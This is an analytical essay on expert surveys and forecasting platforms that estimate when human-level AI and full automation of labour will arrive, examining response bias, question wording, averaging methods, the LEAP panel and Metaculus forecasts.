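The next round, in October 2023, gave very different even-chance dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The surveyors had widened the invitation to authors at six venues, adding three more conferences and a journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 people, and 1,607 messages bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

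The four added venues don't explain the change in the date. They might have moved it by bringing in more optimistic researchers, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original two venues, held opinions that closely matched those of the full sample.

Chance doesn't explain the shift either. A statistical test compared the two rounds using the half of respondents who gave a year for each of three fixed probabilities, after trimming the most extreme answers. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved about 12.5 years earlier, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) had moved an estimated 37.5 years earlier, with an interval from 13 to 62. Researchers clearly expected both events sooner than before, but the size of the shift is far less certain for FAOL, and its headline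 figure of 48 years shouldn't be taken literally.

The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and several competitors followed, all between the two surveys. Oddly, though, the same researchers moved their dates for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys earlier by only one year on average. Most of those dates were already within a decade or so, which left less room for them to move. Even so, the recent systems seem to have changed researchers' views of the distant goal much more than of the steps towards it.

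### The fourth round

In December 2024 the surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the analysts removed those invited by mistake. The respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098.

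AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That looks like a mistake, since AI Impacts itself counts 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

Respondents in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving within 45 years, and respondents in 2024 gave it an even chance within 18. Eight years of that 27-year difference are the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are a change of opinion, nearly all of it since 2022.

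The date moved five years earlier in the fourteen months between the last two rounds, which is a reason to doubt that researchers would still answer 2042 today. At that pace it would have reached about 2034 by November 2026, but two rounds are a poor basis for a trend. And if researchers could tell that they would soon bring the date forward again, they should have done so already.

AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but respondents had answered 21 months earlier, before seeing any AI system released in 2025 or 2026. The previous jump in forecasts followed a single year of surprising releases, so nearly two years of newer systems could have changed the answers a lot. The answers could also have moved in the other direction if the newer systems disappointed some of the people who expected most from them, and only another round of the survey can settle that.

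### Why 2047 keeps coming back

The 2047 date still appears in the news, although it comes entirely from survey answers given in October 2023. One reason is that Grace and colleagues published the results twice, as a preprint in January 2024 and as a peer-reviewed paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

The second publication led to another wave of reports. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* (2025), an article on a business news site, said that researchers had released the survey "this month". It described the 13-year shift since 2022 as a dramatic change in how experts see the future, but did not mention that the change was two years old. By then the next round's answers were ten months old, but AI Impacts had not yet published them.

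In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also used 2047, which was then still the newest published date in the series, but correctly attributed it to a 2023 survey. The ViveUSA article's use of an older date in November 2026 is harder to justify, because the 2042 figure had been public for two months.

The 2047 date is what researchers believed about six months after GPT-4 came out. It is good as history but out of date as a description of what AI researchers think now, and 2042 is somewhat out of date too.

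### The 85% who didn't answer

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take the survey. If they would have given different dates, 2047 is not an accurate summary of the field's views, even if the replies were analyzed correctly.

A 15% response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace compares it with another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4% response rate. A low response rate is still a problem, however, even if other surveys share it.

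The surveyors tried to get replies from people with no special interest in the subject. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the surveyors offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that strong views about AI's dangers would have less effect on who responded.

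They then compared the people who replied with those who didn't. They used public information to look up details such as region, gender, employer and number of citations for random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

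Under-representation distorts the date only if the missing people would have answered differently. Respondents' citation counts had no significant effect on the HLMI dates they gave, and most other characteristics had little effect. But respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else.

By a rough calculation, correcting this bias would change the overall date only slightly. Suppose half of the people on the list had studied in Asia. At 84% of the average response rate, they would make up 42% of the respondents. Restoring the missing 8 percentage points, with an 11-year gap between the two groups' dates, would make the overall date earlier by 0.08 × 11, or a little under one year. AI Impacts also points out that this bias makes HLMI look further away, whereas critics mostly suspect that the survey exaggerates how close it is.

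After headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. People who fear AI may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about it, and perhaps others give up once they see what it contains.

There is good evidence against the second part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Around 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they saw at most its first three pages.

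Grace's best evidence against the charge that people took the survey to spread alarm comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and so had little reason to do that. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is a convincing answer to the charge about the risk estimates, but it doesn't show that the dates are free of bias, because somebody could have ordinary views about risk and unusual ones about timing.

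The most direct check on the dates is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the question can't have dominated the result. But researchers who think the survey is silly may delete the invitation, and comparing employers or citations wouldn't reveal that. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up around a tenth of non-respondents, though she doubts there are that many.

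Open Philanthropy, where Cotra and Carlsmith wrote their reports on computing power and the brain, funded the 2023 survey. Grace says that her team has little reason to please any one funder because funding for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. There is no sign that the funder influenced the answers, but the surveys and the biological-anchor forecasts, which produced similar dates, shared a source of funding.

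### People who were never on the list

Comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot detect a bias that both groups share. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that surveys of AI researchers over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thinks AI is a dead end is less likely to spend a career on it. The authors invited to a survey would then lean towards early dates, whether or not they responded.

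The list also has a gap that probably biases the results in the opposite direction. It consists of people who publish at academic venues, where the companies building the most advanced systems have been publishing less and less. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks these companies' staff are probably under-represented in the 2024 round. Industry researchers have also been reluctant to reply, as was already visible in 2023.

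These employees see new systems before anyone else, sometimes by months, and they know what their companies plan to build. They also have money and reputations at stake in those plans, so their forecasts would need some scepticism too. Including more of them would probably make the date earlier. Portfolio mentions that the typical expert on a separate forecasting panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, although chief executives are not typical employees.

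These problems are a greater risk in the 2024 round than in the previous one. The response rate fell from about 14% in 2023 to 10%, counting every address on the list, including those that bounced. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents for the 2023 round, and the results may not apply to a smaller group of volunteers a year later.

Even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers would measure only their opinions. Researchers know how current systems work, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting human-level AI, because it has not arrived. Grace and colleagues write that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and they cite research in which experts forecast poorly even in their own fields. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that most of the field shares.

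### A poll from October 2026

The Cybernews poll ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, much later than any of the AI Impacts surveys. In it, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already exists. According to Playtech, another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. In total, about two thirds believed that AGI already existed or would exist within five years.

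AGI as Cybernews defined it is a much lower standard than HLMI and could well arrive many years earlier, so the two polls don't show that researchers have moved their date from 2042 to about 2030.

The sample is also small, at 103 people, and it is unclear how well they represent the field. Participants had to have published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, but the paper did not have to be peer reviewed. Even if Cybernews had chosen participants at random from everyone eligible, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. If the sample was not random, the uncertainty is larger.

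Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought that AGI existed or was at most five years away, and 54 said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have held both views. They may expect a breakthrough soon, which is consistent but a risky forecast, since the timing of breakthroughs is usually hard to predict. For superintelligence, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026) reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough necessary.

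The poll still gives some indication of how opinion has changed. In 1972 hardly any of the computer scientists Michie surveyed expected adult-level machine intelligence within ten years. Now a fair number of the published researchers in a small and possibly unrepresentative sample think something like it already exists.

### The dates side by side

The table lists the main result of each survey, in the order the surveys were conducted. Where a survey asked about two standards, the dates follow the order of the standards. The reply counts are for whole surveys, and fewer people answered any one question. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL.

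| Survey and year of answers | Respondents | Replies (response rate) | Standard for the machines | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Intelligence of an adult human | Mostly 20, 50 or over 50 years away |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, the largest from conferences on general AI | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
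| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Authors at AI conferences | 200 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher, 2018 | People attending three AI conferences | 165 | 90% of paid tasks; 99% of paid tasks | 2043; 2068 |
| Zhang, 2019 | Authors at two conferences | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
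| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed (10%) | HLMI; FAOL | 2042; 2098 |
| Cybernews, 2026 | Authors of AI papers, including preprints | 103 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | No 50% date; the median answer was 3 to 5 years away |

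## How wording and averaging move a survey's date

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is an average of two different answers. Grace and colleagues wrote the question in two formats and gave each researcher one of them at random, so their survey is also an experiment on wording. One format put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the other put it 34 years away, in 2057.

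### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the fixed-probabilities format, researchers estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The questions about occupations used 50 years instead of 40. This began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the surveyors kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.) Each researcher had the same format throughout the questionnaire.

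Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers in both formats. If you think HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, you should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. The two groups of researchers gave answers that didn't match, according to the raw 2023 data in Adamczewski's reanalysis. Those asked for a number of years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Those asked for a probability gave a median of only 30% within 20 years, and 50% within 40.

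The same thing happened with other questions. Among researchers asked for the probability that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked for the year when that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Rounding may explain part of the difference, though this is only a guess. The median answers were round numbers in both formats (5, 20 and 50 years in one, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the other), and rounding years won't necessarily produce the same curve as rounding percentages.

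Grace and colleagues had no reason to prefer either format, so they gave them equal weight. They averaged the probabilities for each year, not the two dates, which is why the result is 24 years and not the midpoint of 25.5. This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't correct an error in either format. Using only one format would have given a date of 2040 or 2057, so if one of them measures researchers' real opinions, the published date is off by seven or ten years.

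The survey also contains an indirect estimate. Researchers judged how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and Grace and colleagues extended that progress at a constant speed. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is only weak support for the 24-year forecast, because each projection covers one area and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level. However, the projections may be too long, because they ignore any acceleration, and 60% of the researchers thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

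Wording changed other answers in the survey less. AI Impacts points out that when respondents were asked in four different ways about the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, the median was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. That supports the claim that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. Still, the highest median was twice the lowest, the same ratio as 34 years to 17.

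### Every task and every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date much further than changing the question's format. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some participants when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation, or full automation of labor (FAOL). The 50% dates for tasks and occupations were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 years apart in 2022 and 69 years apart in 2023. Portfolio reports that the gap was 56 years in the 2024 round.

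The gap is large and in the wrong direction. Occupations consist of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others, so the chance of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Yet when researchers gave the chance of each within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI (all tasks) and 2% for FAOL (all occupations).

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, and their own data allow a rough test of each.

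One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question assumed no major disruption to science. The average answers for a 20-year period were 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If this assumption explained the whole gap, and a disruption would rule out automation during that period, the chance of avoiding one would be 12.3 ÷ 34.7, or about 35%. The average researcher would then have to expect a 65% chance that science is derailed within 20 years. The ten-year answers, 18.3% and 6.0%, imply a 67% chance within ten years. AI researchers are unlikely to be this pessimistic, and a risk that builds up over time should be lower after ten years than after twenty. The assumption probably explains a small part of the gap at most.

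Physical work does not explain much either. The word "task" may make people think of computer work, and "occupation" of plumbers and nurses. But the researchers did not expect physical work to remain beyond AI's abilities until the next century. They gave AI an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, and of folding laundry as well as a shop employee within ten.

Researchers who answered about occupations also named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, and many of these were apparently jobs close to the researchers' own. Science came next with 77, then healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Construction and repair work were not among the top five categories.

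It is more plausible that some respondents misread "feasible" as "adopted". Both definitions tell respondents to consider feasibility, so the mistake would have to be more common for occupations, but automating an occupation does sound like actually replacing workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* misreads FAOL in this way but does not misread HLMI. If professional readers make this mistake with the paper in front of them, some respondents surely made it during a 16-minute questionnaire.

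Adoption would have to be very slow to explain the whole gap, however. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median researcher gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 70. Employers would have to keep paying people for 50 years to do work that machines could do better and for less money.

The order of the questions is probably the best explanation. Before they reached FAOL, researchers had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable, then name one of the last occupations and give a date for it. They therefore had a very hard case in mind, and the date for all occupations can't be earlier than the date for the hardest one. The HLMI respondents didn't go through these questions first and may have imagined fairly typical tasks.

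Two other results fit this account. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, three years longer than they expected HLMI to take, even though HLMI is supposed to include every task. Only about 250 people answered about each individual task, so the three-year difference could be noise. Between 2022 and 2023, among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the estimated date moved about 32 years earlier for the last occupation and about 38 years earlier for FAOL, but only about 12 years earlier for HLMI. People's FAOL answers seem to follow their estimates for the hardest job. A future survey could test this directly by putting the same sequence of jobs before the HLMI question.

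Even if the order of the questions explains the gap, it isn't obvious which date is more reliable. Thinking about hard cases usually helps when a question contains the word "every", so respondents who did so may have given the better answer. But they may also have fixated on one job that is hard to automate and given too late a date.

Either way, the gap is a serious problem for anyone who cites AI researchers in support of full automation by 2045. On the 2023 curves, HLMI, which concerns tasks, has a little under a 50% chance by that year. FAOL, which concerns occupations, reaches 10% in 2037 and, in Adamczewski's recalculation, 20% in 2051, so its chance by 2045 is between 10% and 20%. The newer survey doesn't support the claim either, because its even-chance date for occupations is 2098. Anyone who says researchers expect all jobs to be automatable by about 2045 is using the answer to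 the question about tasks.

Academics mostly repeat the earlier date too. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### From three answers to one curve

Before the surveyors could turn each person's three answers into a curve, they had to clean the data. They removed answers in which the probability went down as time went on, a mistake that 196 people had made at least once. If someone had written 2033 where the question wanted a number of years, they changed it to 10. If someone had written "never", they entered 100 million years. (The exact number made no difference to their results.)

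They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches out in time. If Fᵢ(t) is the height of person i's curve after t years, and the person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer picks the two numbers that make

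(p₁ − Fᵢ(t₁))² + (p₂ − Fᵢ(t₂))² + (p₃ − Fᵢ(t₃))²

as small as possible. The last step is to average everybody's curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through all three of a respondent's points, and the fitting sometimes changes what the person said. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happens partly because the fit minimizes squared errors, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, although near the ends it can turn a cautious forecast into near certainty. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that go through all three points, the combined curve hardly moved, so the bad fits have little effect on the headline date.

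The method of averaging matters far more. Suppose that three people have 50% dates of 2030, 2045 and 2150, and that their curves give HLMI a 90%, 50% and 5% chance by 2045. There are at least three ways to summarise them:

- The median person has a 50% date of 2045.
- The averaged curve gives (90 + 50 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 48%, by 2045, so it reaches 50% shortly afterwards.
- The mean of the three dates is 2075.

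If the most sceptical person now moves their 50% date for HLMI to 3000 and gives it no chance by 2045, the median doesn't change. The averaged curve falls slightly, to 47%, but the mean date jumps to 2358. This is why analysts don't average dates. In the real survey, the mean answer for when HLMI becomes 90% likely was about 457,000 years, because some people wrote "never".

When probabilities are averaged, one sceptic can delay the later points on the curve. In the original example of three people, once the two more optimistic ones are certain that HLMI has arrived, the average is two thirds plus a third of the sceptic's probability. It can't reach 80% until the sceptic's probability reaches 40%, which happens not long before 2150, even though most of the group expected HLMI a century earlier.

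Adamczewski's recalculation shows the same effect in the actual data. He also used the median probability in each year instead of the mean, and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, reasoning that they are two wordings of one question.

| Question | How the answers were combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Gamma curves, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
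| Every occupation (FAOL) | Gamma curves, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, pooled | Flexible curves, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2843 figure is not a date that any typical researcher believes in. It comes from a minority who think FAOL is extremely distant or impossible and who hold the average down for centuries. (His 50% date for FAOL is 2110 and not the published 2116, so even a rerun of essentially the same method can move it by six years.)

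The median is less sensitive to such respondents, and it produces a more confident forecast, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. But Adamczewski chose it mainly for convenience and says he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. He is moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement. Pooling stops people from picking whichever date they like, but the pooled date of 2073 falls in a long gap between two groups of answers, and it doesn't answer either question if the two mean different things to respondents.

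He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric result falls to 1.0%. But the geometric method fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many of these researchers did, because a single answer of 0% can make the whole group's result 0%.

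### Disagreement is not sampling error

The researchers disagree more than a single date suggests. In the fixed-probabilities format, 15% of them put the date by which HLMI has an even chance of arriving at most seven years away, and another 15% put it at least 50 years away. The range between those answers, 2030 to 2073, leaves out almost a third of the respondents. For FAOL, the corresponding range is 20 to 200 years away.

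When Adamczewski plotted researchers' probabilities of FAOL for 2080 and 2100, he found one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. An average close to 50% therefore represents hardly any researcher's view.

Few of the researchers seem to realise how unusual their opinions are. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said a moderate amount and 44% said not much.

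Respondents' backgrounds account for only some of the spread in their dates. The 11-year gap between respondents educated in Asia and the rest is large for a difference between groups, but much smaller than the differences between individuals. Asian-educated researchers also gave earlier dates than North American ones in 2016 and 2022. The number of years a person had worked in the field made no significant difference.

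The 95% confidence interval on the published graphs estimates sampling error, which is how much the average might have differed if chance had picked other researchers from the same population. Analysts calculate it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing respondents and measuring how much the average curve moves. The interval is narrow because 1,714 people answered about HLMI. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of opinion, which is much wider. An interval containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the entire graph.

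The confidence interval also narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the survey had more respondents, and Grace and colleagues warn that this isn't a sign of growing agreement. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the average opinion, but it doesn't reduce the 17-year gap between the two formats or the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, because every respondent still answers some version of the question.

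### A shift of five years

The latest move in the HLMI date, from 2047 to 2042, could be a real change of opinion even though neither date is reliable to within five years. If the surveyors again used the same question formats in the same proportions, any bias from the wording should affect both rounds about equally and mostly cancel out when the two dates are compared.

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went from 24 years away in 2023 to 18. Respondents answer in years from the day of the survey, so repeating their 2023 answers would have moved the date slightly later. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) also moved earlier, by 18 years, so the change is less likely to be a quirk of one question.

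Chance is harder to rule out for the latest shift, of five years, than for the previous one. Grace and colleagues' test of the change between 2022 and 2023 had a margin of about five years either way. The margin for the latest change should be somewhat narrower, because the 2022 round was the smallest of the last three. Scaling by the number of respondents gives roughly four years, if the answers were about as scattered and the same share of respondents saw the question. The latest shift is only just outside that margin, which also doesn't account for who chose to reply, and the response rate was lower in 2024.

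The trend also depends on which probability you track. The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. From 2016 to 2023, that date moved two years later, while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier. Dates for occupations have moved even more. The FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier, although only 97 people had answered about FAOL in 2016.

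The latest shift is decent evidence that researchers at the end of 2024 expected HLMI sooner than researchers had a year earlier. But it is too small to determine whether to plan for 2042 or 2047, because asking for a probability instead of a year changed the answer by more than three times as much.

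## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

AI Impacts drew up a new list of authors for each round of its survey, so changes in the HLMI date may come partly from different people answering. A forecasting panel questions the same people repeatedly. Its organisers also try to write questions that can later be settled, and they score the answers. Prediction platforms, where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time, also settle questions and score forecasts.

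### Who sits on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Superforecasters are people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments. Most of those in LEAP qualified by finishing in the most accurate 2% in a geopolitical tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

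The organisers wanted experts policymakers were likely to consult. They took computer scientists from lists of highly cited authors and top-rated conference papers, economists from similar lists and from conferences on AI, industry staff from the contributors to leading models, and policy staff from think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. Invitees could also recommend others.

Of the roughly 4,000 people on the final lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The other 59 of the 339 participants probably joined on someone's recommendation. The completion rate among people in industry was 3.5%. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about advanced AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, while staff of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered.

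Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, and their results barely changed. This suggests that imbalances in affiliation and employer had little effect, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody recorded. LEAP also shares a funder, Open Philanthropy, with the 2023 survey.

### Asking again, and keeping score

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its panel's first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Asking the same people twice also showed that, across the two groups, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

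LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one, against about 16 for the AI Impacts questionnaire. It also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is a simple example. If you give an event probability p, your penalty is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If you really believe the probability is q, the penalty you should expect is

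q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p = q. Exaggerating in either direction costs you, provided that somebody eventually settles the question.

### The AGI question

The panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The institute defined it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation in every sector, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
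- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

(A footnote to the institute's report gives a different version, in which AI has to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

Panelists forecast this event indirectly. They gave the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster's 50% date was 2047. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the ninth wave, which ran from May to June and covered catastrophes, cybercrime and regulation but didn't include a new date for AGI.

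Settling the question by a vote means nobody has to test an AI system in every office job. But experts may take years to agree that AGI exists, so the vote could come later than the technology.

Votes also make the results easy to misreport. In the first wave, panelists predicted which of three scenarios the average panelist would say was closest to reality by 2030, and the average expert gave the "rapid" one 23%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported this as the chance of the tech leaders' timeline "actually happening". But the rapid scenario could be the closest of the three without everything in it coming true, so the experts would presumably give that a lower chance.

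### What 80% and 2050 imply for 2045

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The same adjustment gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between these points gives about 31% by 2045 and 50% by about 2057. Superforecasters reach 40% in 2047, so they also put the chance of AGI by 2045 below even odds.

These numbers are approximate, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. Suppose that three panelists give AGI a 40%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100. Supposing that it does, they give it a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of coming by 2050, though not necessarily in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. The true median depends on who gave which answers:

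- If the order is the same, the three overall chances are 8%, 40% and 90%, with a median of 40%.
- If the person at 80% said 90% and the person at 100% said 50%, they are 8%, 72% and 50%, with a median of 50%.
- If the person at 40% said 50%, the person at 80% said 20% and the person at 100% said 90%, they are 20%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 20%.

People who are more confident that AGI will come probably also expect it sooner, and if so, multiplying the medians works well. The institute could find out by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

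The conclusion about 2045 doesn't depend on this. Even assuming that AGI arrives this century, at least half of the experts gave 2050 or later as the date by which it was 50% likely. Allowing for the chance that it arrives later or never can only lower their probabilities, so at least half of them must think AGI by 2045 is less than 50% likely.

### A Ferrari and 24 rooms

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people have been predicting two versions of general AI since 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, asks for a single system that can do four things:

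- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for conversational programs
- do well on Winograd questions, where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- score at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

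The system must also be able to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game, which rules out four separate programs presented as one.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) requires more. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which reproduces the conditions, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it. Given suitable robot hardware, it must follow instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields and solve interview-level programming problems on its first attempt. One demonstration each is enough for the Turing test and the car assembly.

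The community's 50% dates moved as follows, with the dates for 25% and 75% in brackets where they are known.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| About July 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029), or August 2028 | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036), or October 2032 |

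The last row has two dates for each question because records of Metaculus from about that time differ. The community's most recent forecast for general AI is therefore between late 2030 and late 2032, and it is unclear whether it has returned to its early 2025 date.

Forecasters' 50% date for general AI moved more than three years later between February and October 2025. Some of that shift happens automatically as time passes without the event. In February, forecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026. If that probability was spread evenly, about 10 percentage points of it fell in the eight months to October 2025, which passed without general AI. Removing those points and rescaling the rest moves the 50% date to around the end of 2031, which accounts for about half of the actual shift. The other half must come from forecasters growing more sceptical or from new people joining.

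Earlier shifts in the forecasts were much larger. The Decoder reported that the predicted date for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

### Objections to the conditions

Critics disagree about whether the conditions are too easy or too hard. A Manifold user who set up the play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could still satisfy the stronger question. Traders gave a 76% chance that whichever system satisfied it wouldn't deserve the name AGI. Only seven people traded, and the market's creator decides the result, but the worry is reasonable. A developer could train one model specifically on all four of the weaker question's tasks, and it might be useless at most jobs.

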